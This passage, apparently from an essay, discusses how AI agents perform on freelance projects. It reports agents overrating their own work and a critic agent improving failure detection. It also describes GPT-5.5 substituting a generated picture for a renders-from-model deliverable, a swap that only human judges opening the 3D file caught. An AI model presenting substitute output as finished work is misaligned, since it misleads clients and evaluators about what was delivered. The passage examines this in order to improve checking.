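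The freelance projects provide some evidence about this, and it is less flattering. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work and rarely examine it critically. It improved the results by adding a second agent as a critic, which opens the files, compares them with the brief and sends the work back for revision. The combined system was better at noticing failure than the first agent alone. Using a separate critic doesn't count against the machine as a whole, since a person's ability to criticise their own work may also depend on a separate part of the mind, as Minsky suggested. But somebody had to design the arrangement, and it worked because the agents didn't check their work enough without it.

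In another project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5, an older model, built a malformed 3D model with no surface textures, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that didn't come from the 3D model. The agent had found another way to make a picture when its usual means were inadequate, but the result didn't meet the client's goal because a builder couldn't use it to check the design. Human judges caught the substitution by opening the 3D file. An automated judge that can't operate the software reliably would probably have missed it, and might have scored it as a success.
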